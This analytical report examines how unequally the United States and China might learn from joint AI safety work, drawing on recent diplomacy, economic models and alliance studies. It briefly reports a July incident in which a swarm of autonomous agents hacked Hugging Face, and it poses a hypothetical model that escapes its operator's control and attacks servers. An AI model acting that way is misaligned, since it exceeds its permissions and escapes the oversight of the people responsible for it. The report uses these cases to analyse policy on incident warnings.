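# Unequal Learning When Rival States Work Together on AI Safety

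## The problem and the state of US-China talks on AI

When two rival states run a technical project together, one can gain more usable knowledge than the other, even if both contribute equally and receive the same results. Suppose the United States and China jointly test whether an AI model would help someone attack a power grid. Both governments receive the same report, with tables showing where the model refused, complied and failed. One country has many engineers who have trained models of this class. They recognise the pattern of failures, trace it to a particular stage of training and change that stage in their own models, which also become more reliable at other tasks. The other country's engineers learn that the model is dangerous in certain situations but can do little with the rest of the report.

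The US and Chinese governments have announced no joint test of any AI model, so this case is hypothetical. Their publicly known dealings on AI consist of talks, statements and a promised channel for warnings. Evidence on who would learn more from joint work therefore has to come mostly from economic models, companies that worked with their competitors, and earlier projects between rival states in space, fusion and nuclear safety. The question became more pressing in 2026, when officials began to discuss exchanging methods for testing AI models.

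### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, September 2026) gives two examples, Mythos from the American company Anthropic and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge.

AI safety work is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also covers technical methods for governing AI. In this wide sense, safety work includes testing whether a model would guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and building a device to check how much computing power a training run used.

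Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. It depends largely on what one already knows. If a cardiologist and a lawyer study the same heart scan, only the cardiologist can use what it shows to treat patients. In the joint test above, the country with the experienced engineers has more absorptive capacity for that report.

Some know-how never gets into a report because it is hard to write down and passes mainly through working together. This is called tacit knowledge. A written protocol can list the questions testers ask a model, but it will seldom convey how an experienced tester can tell that a model failed only because the task was poorly set up, and that it would succeed after another afternoon's work on the instructions.

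A joint project is responsible only for the learning it adds to a baseline, which is what each side would have learned anyway from papers, published models, hiring, trade or spying. If both countries would have read about a test method in a conference paper six months later, the project gave them a six-month head start. The baseline between the United States and China is not small. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the two countries collaborate with each other more than those in any other pair of countries. They also report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, though most American safety research still has no foreign co-author. Knowledge has also passed through companies. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design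 that greatly advanced the field.

A country suffers a net loss if it would have done better to stay out, counting both its own benefits and how much the rival's gain matters to it. Suppose the joint test lets country A repair one dangerous flaw, while country B uses the report to improve a model for its armed forces. A may also be safer because B's models are now less likely to cause an accident that would hurt both countries. A suffers a net loss only if B's military improvement matters more to A than the repair and the added safety combined, so joining can be the right choice for A even if B learns more.

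Governments worry about this outcome. Bucknall and colleagues list it among the risks of cooperating on AI safety. A state that leads, or believes it leads, may refuse to cooperate because its rival could close the gap. The rival might apply the joint results directly or benefit from knowledge and resources that the leader had to share for the project. Either state could gain more from cooperating, since the leader usually has more absorptive capacity but the follower has more left to learn.

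### Coordination and collaboration

How much one side can learn also depends on how much the other side shows it, and Bucknall and colleagues offer useful terms for this. They use "coordination" when several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals that each pursues independently and in parallel, "collaboration" when the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, and "cooperation" for both. They acknowledge that scholars of international relations and management use these words differently, so when an official statement promises "cooperation", readers cannot tell from the word alone which kind its drafters meant.

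The Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI is an example of coordination. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide the technology well, but they did not undertake any joint effort to act on it. An example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to examine advanced models.

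Coordination leaves little room for unequal learning, because a minister who signs a statement discloses only what the government is willing to say in public. Collaboration leaves much more, because testers who work side by side also show each other how they choose tasks, how hard they push a model to bring out its abilities, how they score the answers, and which results alarm them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and colleagues pick it up without anyone deciding to share it. An exchange of written practices falls somewhere in between, since the two sides don't work together but a detailed enough document can still convey methods.

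### The official record, 2024 to 2026

According to Bucknall and colleagues, AI first became a summit-level topic in 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping. In May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a dialogue devoted to AI, with more meetings planned. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that both sides also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. Either government can keep such a promise within its own armed forces without showing the other anything.

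The subject came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026, this time between Xi and President Donald Trump. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same report that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing was interested in guardrails.

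Accounts differ on how firmly the United States and China committed to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to launch a new round, whereas Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. Chow also reported the view of former American officials that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, so some on the American side see learning about China as a reason to hold them.

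The dialogue took shape within a week in September. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters afterwards that a US-China AI dialogue now existed. He said Washington had also proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Such a system might cover an event in July recounted by Lim and Kok, in which an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face.

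Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Geneva meeting was more than two years earlier, so "first" must mean the first under the trade mechanism. The arrangement put economic officials in charge of the subject.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The seventh item on the Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese wording together, and the two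 are nearly the same. The American text says "super intelligence" instead of "AI", because the Trump administration uses that term for the technology in general, and it puts the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

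The channel is modest, which its supporters see as an advantage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require strategic trust, only that the two countries acknowledge they share certain vulnerabilities. But earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

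玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, soon published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), which set out what the November round might settle. Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations had told the account that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests a common classification of AI risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if it fails to do so. Finally, it suggests a wider framework in which more countries have a say.

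Bessent described the American expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He mentioned the direct alert channel again and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

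Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting lasted an hour, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent announced only one result on AI afterwards, saying that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and that no AI system should act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers much more than the 2024 nuclear understanding but is vaguer, and nine days after the meeting Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work.

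In the same week, on Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that the dialogue round due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still ahead on 17 November. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover next, still gave November as the date of the next round. No announcement of a session or document from one has come to light. The two sides may have met without publicity,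 as they did in September, when the session took place within trade talks and became public only afterwards. The governments may also regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. Either way, the only known result from November is the understanding on military decisions.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists two unfinished commercial issues for that meeting: tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Neither government has publicly promised an AI agreement for Miami.

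### How much of this is joint technical work

On the public record, none of the US-China arrangements on AI is joint work on AI safety. The nuclear and military understandings are coordination, since each government applies them to its own forces. The dialogue and the incident channel are means of communication, and what either side could learn through them depends on rules the governments have not published. EconoTimes observes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

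Those rules matter for learning as well as for safety. Suppose that China warns the United States that a model has escaped its operator's control and is attacking certain servers. The warning helps American defenders but reveals little about how Chinese laboratories build models. A full account of the cause would reveal more, because it would have to describe how the model was trained and monitored and which safeguard failed. Engineers who already understood such systems could use that description at home.

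The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects comes closest to technical work. It could mean sharing a list of the hazards each country tests for, which would reveal little, or sharing test questions, scoring software and detailed notes on how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, which would reveal far more. The side with more people ready to apply this more detailed material would gain more from it. If the two governments then ran the tests together, they would be collaborating, and the hypothetical power grid case would become a real one.

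The people with most of the relevant know-how are currently absent from the talks. Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system does not involve the private sector, where companies such as Anthropic and Moonshot AI build the models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher on AI governance in Singapore, told them that the competition would change little, as companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. Without those companies' engineers, the official talks can pass on very little tacit knowledge in either direction.

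## Models of who learns more and when an unequal gain is a loss

Economists have modelled how much a firm learns from its competitors, and international relations scholars have modelled when a state should mind that its partner gains more than it does. A government considering joint AI safety work with a rival needs the economic models to estimate how unequal the learning would be, and the international relations models to judge whether the inequality would be a net loss.

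### How much each side absorbs

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal published the standard equation in 1989, in *Innovation and Learning*. They wrote it for firms in one industry, but it can also describe two countries:

z_i = M_i + g_i × (t × sum of M_j + T)

Here z_i is the new technical knowledge that firm i gains, M_i is the firm's own research, and the sum of M_j is the research of all its competitors. The spillover, t, is the fraction of the competitors' research that becomes available to others, for instance through publications or departing staff. T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as university and government research. g_i is the share of the available knowledge from both sources that firm i absorbs. If g_i is zero, the firm learns only from its own research.

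The important assumption is that g_i rises with M_i, so a firm that does research gets the results and a better ability to use other firms' results. In this model, spillovers therefore encourage research, because a firm that does none can't use the findings that leak from its competitors. Spillovers also discourage research, as economists had usually expected, because competitors can use a firm's findings without paying for them.

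Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, use the psychology of learning to explain why prior knowledge makes learning easier. People remember new facts better when they can connect them to something they already know. Students who had already learned Pascal, for example, learned LISP much more effectively than students whose first programming language was LISP. Experience also helps a firm judge which new results matter. Hiring experts is only a partial substitute, because new technical staff need considerable time to learn how the firm works, and much of that knowledge is tacit. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may therefore never get back in, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", because it no longer notices the signs that it should return and returning has become more expensive.

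They tested the idea on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is hard to use. The data fit this prediction. Spending rose more with the relevance of basic sciences, whose findings take a lot of work to apply, than with the relevance of applied sciences. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even spent more where more knowledge leaked to competitors. The test is indirect because it measures how much firms spent, not how much they absorbed.

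Prior research matters most when the knowledge is complex, unwritten, fast-changing or built on many earlier findings. It makes no difference when the knowledge takes no special expertise to use. For example, both countries could make equal use of a warning not to connect a certain model to a power station. In fast-moving fields, besides the cost of joining the project, a member has to pay for research at home before it can use what the project produces.

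In the equation, a follower with more left to learn can also gain more than a better learner. Suppose country X does 80 units of research and absorbs 60 percent of what reaches it, while country Y does 20 units and absorbs 20 percent. A joint project raises the spillover between them from 0.5 to 1. X now sees another 10 units of Y's research and absorbs 6 of them. Y sees another 40 units of X's research and absorbs 8. Y gains more even though X is three times better at learning. If Y absorbed only 10 percent, it would gain 4 units and X would gain more.

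The growth of whole economies shows the same two forces. According to *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion and Jaravel, 2015), a country far behind the technological frontier can advance quickly by copying, but copying takes skilled workers, and the further behind a country is, the more of them it needs. So some countries catch up, while others can't use the new knowledge and fall further behind.

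Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, find two faults in the 1989 equation. The share of outside knowledge that a firm absorbs depends only on its own research, regardless of how much there is to absorb. The equation also implies that a firm's own research is always more valuable when outside knowledge is harder to absorb. They show that this can hold only up to a point, because preparation is wasted on knowledge that is almost impossible to absorb. In their own model, the cost of absorption weakens the case for governments to encourage joint research ventures, even if the partners share all their information.

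Another simplification is that each firm has a single g, whoever it is learning from. In 1998, Michael Lubatkin and Peter Lane proposed a measure for pairs of firms called relative absorptive capacity, which is how well one firm can learn from a particular partner and depends on how alike the two are. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a 2009 review by Volberda, Foss and Lyles, reports that similarity matters more than research spending when firms share knowledge directly. By the same logic, a country might learn a lot from an ally's laboratory and much less from a rival's if the rival's engineers use different chips, software and working methods.

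### Learning for the project and learning for oneself

A partner can use what it learns for the project or only for itself. *The Scope of Alliances* (1998) defines benefits as common if they go to all participants in an alliance and private if they go to only some. In a joint AI project, fewer accidents would be a common benefit, and a better military model would be a private one.

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, argue that partners compete most severely when private benefits are large relative to common ones. This is mainly because a firm can collect its private benefit as soon as it has learned what it came for, but gets the common benefit only if the partners stay until the joint work is finished. Suppose firm A has learned all it wants, the joint result is six months away, and A gives up 1 unit of value for each month it stays. A will stay if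 its share of the result is worth 10 units, but leave if it is worth 4. Firm B can foresee this, so it tries to finish learning first and shows A as little as possible in the meantime. That gives A the same reason to hurry, and both firms race to finish learning and leave.

The size of a firm's private benefits depends on what it does outside the alliance. A firm with many other products can use a partner's skills in more places. Khanna and his co-authors call their measure of this relative scope. Governments have unusually many outside uses for technical knowledge, including weapons, intelligence and support for domestic industry. The United States and China would therefore probably both find large private benefits in a joint AI project.

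The idea of a learning race owes much to Gary Hamel's 1991 study of company alliances, and it has critics. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, found the framework of private and common benefits interesting but somewhat disconnected from how managers run alliances. He later made the more basic objection that a firm that expects to lose the race has no reason to enter it.

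*Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) models that difficulty. Two firms first decide whether to pay the cost of sharing knowledge. They then bargain over the joint result, and either can threaten to leave with what it has learned. Suppose the result is worth 10 and sharing costs each firm 3. After sharing, firm F could leave with knowledge worth 5, while firm A could leave with nothing. If each firm gets the value it could have left with plus half of the remainder, F receives 7.5 and A receives 2.5. Sharing would cost A more than it receives, so A refuses and F gets nothing either. If F could limit in advance the value it could leave with to 3, F would receive 6.5 and A would receive 3.5, which is more than sharing costs each of them.

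A firm can therefore profit from making itself a worse learner. Arora and his co-authors suggest that this may explain why Intel, Toyota and Cisco appear to have put up barriers that keep some of their staff from seeing partners' knowledge. This works only if the partner trusts the barrier. Over many years, a supplier can watch how Toyota treats its other suppliers, but a government has much less chance to find out whether its rival's safety researchers pass their notes to the armed forces.

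### When a state should mind the gap

In these models, a firm cares about its partner's gain only if that gain reduces the firm's own profit. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also worry that a partner may later become an enemy, with no world government to protect them. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it if its partner would benefit more.

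Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap. If V is 4 and W is 6, the deal is worth 2 when k is 1 and −2 when k is 3. Grieco expected k to be small between long-standing allies, larger between adversaries, and larger in matters of security than prosperity. His main evidence came from the trade codes that the United States and the European Community agreed in 1979. Some codes worked much worse than others, which Grieco attributed partly to European fears about American gains.

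Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the fear of a partner gaining more weakens quickly when more than two states are involved. Suppose A gains 5 from a deal with B, B gains 6, and C stays out. A falls 1 behind B but moves 5 ahead of C. If A refuses, B may make the same deal with C, and A then falls behind both. The argument applies well to trade, where there are many possible partners. It is weaker for frontier AI, because the United States and China measure themselves mainly against each other.

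*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Robert Powell, 1991) models states that care only about their own gains, not about the gap as such. They can cooperate at first, but later either state may use what it has gained to attack the other. If the expected losses from war are low enough to make an attack worthwhile, the partner's larger gain is a danger and cooperation breaks down. If the losses would be too high, attacking isn't worthwhile even with that advantage, so the gap doesn't matter.

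Powell's version is the most useful for joint AI work because the weight on the gap depends on what the rival has learned and could do with it. The weight should be large if the rival learns something that helps its drones recognise targets, and close to zero if it learns how to keep a medical chatbot from recommending a lethal dose. Grieco's k depends largely on who the rival is, so it would differ less between these two cases.

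### What checking an agreement reveals

In a joint project, each side also needs to check what the other tells it, and checks can reveal more than the point in question. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled this problem for a state that could arm in secret and another that wants to be sure it doesn't. An agreement needs enough openness to make cheating too risky, but inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. If they learn too much, their government does better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

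If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, there would be no maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their clearest example is Iraq. By 1996 the country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and no agreement was possible.

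The trade-off is milder when an outsider can see the weapons without much help. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide from spies. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspections would expose how low its stocks had fallen. Inspections can also be designed to reveal less. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

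AI resembles the aircraft more than the warships, because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. *When the world's at stake*, an article in the American security magazine War on the Rocks, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to checking AI agreements. It adds that some arms agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable, whereas a state that hopes for a lasting AI monopoly may see no reason to hold back.

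Coe and Vaynman wrote about military weaknesses, but the same problem arises with technical skill. If China reports that one of its models passed a safety test, American officials will want to know whether it was the model Chinese companies actually use and how hard the testers tried to make it fail. To answer, China has to disclose more about the model and its methods. Neither side can disclose nothing and still expect the other to trust its results.

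### A worked illustration

The following formula is this report's own illustration. It combines the ideas above, and the numbers are invented.

V_A = s + G_A − w × (G_B − G_A)

G_B = a_B × d_A

G_A = a_A × d_B

V_A is what the project is worth to country A compared with staying out, so a negative value is a net loss. The common benefit is s. G_A and G_B are what each country learns, calculated as the amount the other country discloses beyond the baseline (d) multiplied by the share the learner absorbs (a). The weight A puts on the gap in learning is w. It has the same role as Grieco's k but should depend, as in Powell's model, on what B can do with its knowledge.

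Suppose the common benefit is 3. A discloses 10 units and B absorbs 60 percent of them, so B learns 6. B discloses 4 units and A absorbs half of them, so A learns 2. If A gives the gap of 4 a weight of 0.5, the project is worth 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 to A. With a weight of 1.5, it is worth 3 + 2 − 6 = −1, and A should stay out. A breaks even at a weight of 1.25. B gains at any weight because it learns more than A.

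A could respond by disclosing half as much, which would cut what B learns to 3 units. This might also harm the project, so the table includes a case in which the common benefit falls to 2.

| What A does | Value to A at w = 0.5 | Value to A at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses 10 units, common benefit 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Discloses 5 units, common benefit still 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Discloses 5 units, common benefit falls to 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

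Halving disclosure keeps 3 units of knowledge from B, which is worth 3 × w to A. The cut benefits A as long as the common benefit falls by less than that. If the weight w is 0.5, A should accept a fall of no more than 1.5, but if it is 1.5, A should accept a fall of up to 4.5, which is more than the whole common benefit. A government that fears its rival this much will keep cutting disclosure even if the project no longer makes anyone safer.

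The formula also leaves out how the common benefit depends on B's learning. A safety method can prevent accidents in B only if B's engineers absorb it. Suppose every unit B learns adds 0.5 to the common benefit, which again gives 3 when B learns 6 units. A then gains 0.5 and loses w for each unit B learns. If w is below 0.5, A should want B to learn as much as possible. If w is 1.5, A loses 1 with every unit B learns, so it would do best if B learned nothing, but then there would be no common benefit.

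A can avoid this dilemma if it can separate the safety method from the knowledge that makes B more powerful. Suppose B still learns 6 units but can use only 2 of them against A. The relevant gap then falls to zero, and the project is worth 5 to A whatever weight A gives the gap. How far A can separate the two depends on the kind of AI safety work.

### Whether a safer rival moves faster

In the models so far, a safer B is always good for A. But B might use a better safety method to develop AI faster at the same risk as before. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had reacted similarly to compulsory safety equipment, driving more dangerously until the benefit was gone.

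The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) can be used to examine this possibility for AI. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

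Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses caution c, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than c − L, which gives the follower a chance of about c − L of a safe win. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × c to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind as long as c is no higher than L/e, which is the most caution the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent.

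Even a government that doesn't care about relative gains therefore has a reason to worry about unequal learning. If a joint project passes on enough capability to shrink the lead to 0.2, the leader can exercise caution of only 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 percent. If the project instead builds enough goodwill to cut enmity to 0.3 while the lead stays the same, the leader can exercise full caution, and the risk falls to zero.

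One can test the objection by adding to the model a safety method that prevents a fixed share of disasters at any level of caution. The next table gives the risk with the original lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, assuming that the leader is as cautious as competition allows. This extension and its numbers are again only illustrative.

| Who can use the method | Risk if the method prevents 20% of disasters | Risk if it prevents 50% |
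|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 40% | 40% |
| Leader only | 27% | 13% |
| Both teams | 52% | 35% |
| Follower only | 70% | 70% |

If both teams have the weaker method and the leader keeps its caution at 0.6, the risk falls from 40 to 32 percent. But the method also makes overtaking safer for the follower, so the leader has to cut its caution to 0.35 to stay ahead. This raises the risk to 52 percent, higher than without the method. The stronger method does reduce the risk, but only to 35 percent, instead of the 20 percent it would reach if the leader's caution were unchanged. In this model, then, a safer rival does move faster, and a weak safety method can increase the risk.

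It also matters which team can use the method. If only the leader can use it, the follower has more reason to wait for the leader to win safely, and the leader can be more careful. If only the follower can use it, the leader has to hurry without any protection of its own, and the risk rises to 70 percent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that one team wins everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the United States and China both run powerful models at the same time, and an accident with either country's models could hurt both. A follower that can't use the safety method is then a danger in itself, which the table doesn't show. The model also assumes that a team can gain speed only by giving up caution, while some safety methods may not slow a team down at all.

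Joint testing could also affect a race by showing each side how capable the other is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found two opposing effects in a related model. Two sides race harder when they discover that their capabilities are close, but both can be more careful when they discover a large gap. With China only slightly behind at the frontier, the first effect seems more likely.

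The two governments could agree to limit how fast they develop AI, so that a safety method would not let either of them go faster. Each would have to check that the other was complying, and those checks would again reveal some of the knowledge that helps a country win the race.

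## What studies of company alliances found

Companies often form alliances with their competitors, so researchers have many cases to study in which one partner might have learned more than the other. They can't observe learning directly, so they have relied on interviews, surveys, patent citations and share prices.

### What makes one partner learn more

In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Hamel (1991) examined nine international alliances in detail. He concluded that some partners learn much better than others, and that the difference comes from intent, transparency and receptivity. Intent is a firm's determination to learn its partner's skills. Transparency is how open a firm's own skills are to being observed and learned by its partner. Receptivity is how ready and able a firm is to learn from what it observes.

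Intent matters because a firm can use a partner's skill without acquiring it. A carmaker that buys engines from its partner benefits from the partner's skill only while the alliance lasts, but if it learns to build the engines, it keeps the skill. *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (Mowery, Oxley and Silverman, 1996) repeats one of Hamel's examples, an American maker of industrial products that had worked with a Japanese firm for 20 years. An American executive complained that the Japanese had learned the business, mastered the process technology and "today challenge us outside Japan".

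The same case illustrates transparency, because the Americans must have let their partner see much of how they worked. A competitor can rarely work out a manufacturing process from the finished product. On receptivity, Hamel suggested that American and British firms were often too arrogant to learn from their partners, while French firms learned almost as well as Japanese ones. Mowery and his co-authors say such claims about whole nations generalise very broadly from minimal evidence.

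Hamel also argued that unequal learning shifts bargaining power. Suppose only firm A's engineers can run a process that firm B needs. B has to accept A's terms until its own engineers can run the process, and then it can demand a larger share of the profits or leave. An alliance may therefore last only because one partner depends on the other, so Hamel doubted that longevity is a sign of success. He also thought that how partners work together may affect learning more than the legal structure of the alliance. In a joint AI test, who attends and what they can see might matter more than the wording of the agreement.

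Nine alliances are enough to suggest causes, but not to establish how often one partner outlearns the other.

### Why partners hold back

Larsson and colleagues (1998), in *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma*, used receptivity and transparency to describe five strategies that a partner can follow.

| Strategy | Receptivity | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | High | High |
| Competition | High | Low |
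| Compromise | Moderate | Moderate |
| Accommodation | Low | High |
| Avoidance | Low | Low |

A firm that wants as much as possible for itself will choose competition, which means learning all it can and showing nothing. Suppose a firm gains 3 from seeing its partner's skills and loses 1 from showing its own, because the partner may use them against it. If both firms show their skills, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. Whatever its partner does, a firm is better off by 1 if it shows nothing. But if both show nothing, neither learns anything and both end up with 0.

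The numbers are invented, but they show why it is tempting to exploit a good partner and why doing so destroys what the partners could have learned together. Larsson and colleagues expect partners to do better if they have worked together before, trust each other, have a lot to gain from learning and think long term. For example, if two firms exchange results every month, each can respond to the other's silence by withholding its next result.

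Earlier case studies and surveys only partly supported this framework. Many of the researchers had recorded either how receptive the partners were or how transparent they were, but not both, so their results couldn't show how two strategies interact.

### Similar partners

Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin tested their idea of relative absorptive capacity on research alliances between drug and biotechnology companies. They treated one firm in each pair as the student and the other as the teacher. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity: Antecedents, Models and Outcomes*, explain that Lane and Lubatkin expected the student to learn more if the two firms were alike in three respects:

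- They have similar basic knowledge but different specialised knowledge, so the student can understand the teacher and still has something to learn.
- They have similar organisational structures and pay policies, which affect how a firm handles new knowledge.
- They have similar ideas about the commercial purposes that knowledge should serve.

The results supported the idea that shared basic knowledge helps partners learn from each other. Drug companies learned more from partners whose employees published in many of the same scientific outlets as their own employees did. By this measure, American and Chinese AI researchers should be able to learn a lot from each other, since they already write many papers together. But their laboratories may be much less alike in how they organise work and what they would use the knowledge for.

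How much a firm learns depends on its own abilities as well as its similarity to its partner. *Cross-border R&D Alliances, Absorptive Capacity and Technology Learning*, a study of chemical and pharmaceutical firms, reports that a firm's own absorptive capacity has a pronounced effect, whoever its partner is. Firms learned more if they were quick to adopt new technologies and had experience from earlier alliances.

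### What patents show

Mowery and colleagues measured learning with patents, which list the earlier patents they build on. If 200 of the 10,000 citations in firm A's patents are to firm B's patents, A's citation rate for B is 2 percent. If the rate rises to 3 percent after the firms form an alliance, A has probably learned from B.

They applied this measure to 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American firm, and to 858 pairs of firms that had no alliance with each other. They added the two partners' citation rates for each other and compared the total before and after. On average, the total rose only 0.06 percentage points more for allied pairs than for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the size of the change, whether up or down, was 0.62 points greater for allied pairs, which is large because the total before an alliance averaged only 0.57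 percent.

Some partners had therefore become more alike, and others less alike. The total rose in only 191 of the 792 alliances. Partners can become less alike because an alliance lets them specialise. If one firm designs a chip and the other manufactures it, they need to exchange only enough information to fit their work together, and neither has to learn how to do the other's work.

The researchers then examined which firms learned most in the 191 alliances where the total had risen. Firms that had cited their partner more before the alliance increased those citations more. Each additional percentage point before the alliance was associated with a further rise of 0.68 points, or 1.8 points in a smaller sample of 155 observations with financial data. Research spending as a share of sales made no detectable difference, and larger firms learned less. Japanese firms learned no more than others,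 although many Americans at the time feared they would.

These results describe how much firms learned in alliances where some learning took place. The researchers left out alliances in which the total fell or stayed the same, so the results can't be used to predict whether a given alliance will lead to learning at all.

The lack of an effect from research spending fits poorly with the idea that a firm learns from others by doing more research itself. *R&D/Returns Causality* raises a related puzzle. Studies usually find that firms that do more research also benefit more from their rivals' research, but it is unclear what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from competitors that each do 5 percent. Perhaps some firms are better at research, so they spend more on it and earn more from it.

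Timing may also explain part of the discrepancy. In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) followed patent citations over the course of alliances and found that learning first rises and then falls. Firms that spent heavily on research learned more slowly at first but considerably faster later. A comparison of citations before and after an alliance could miss this difference if the slow start and the later gains cancel out.

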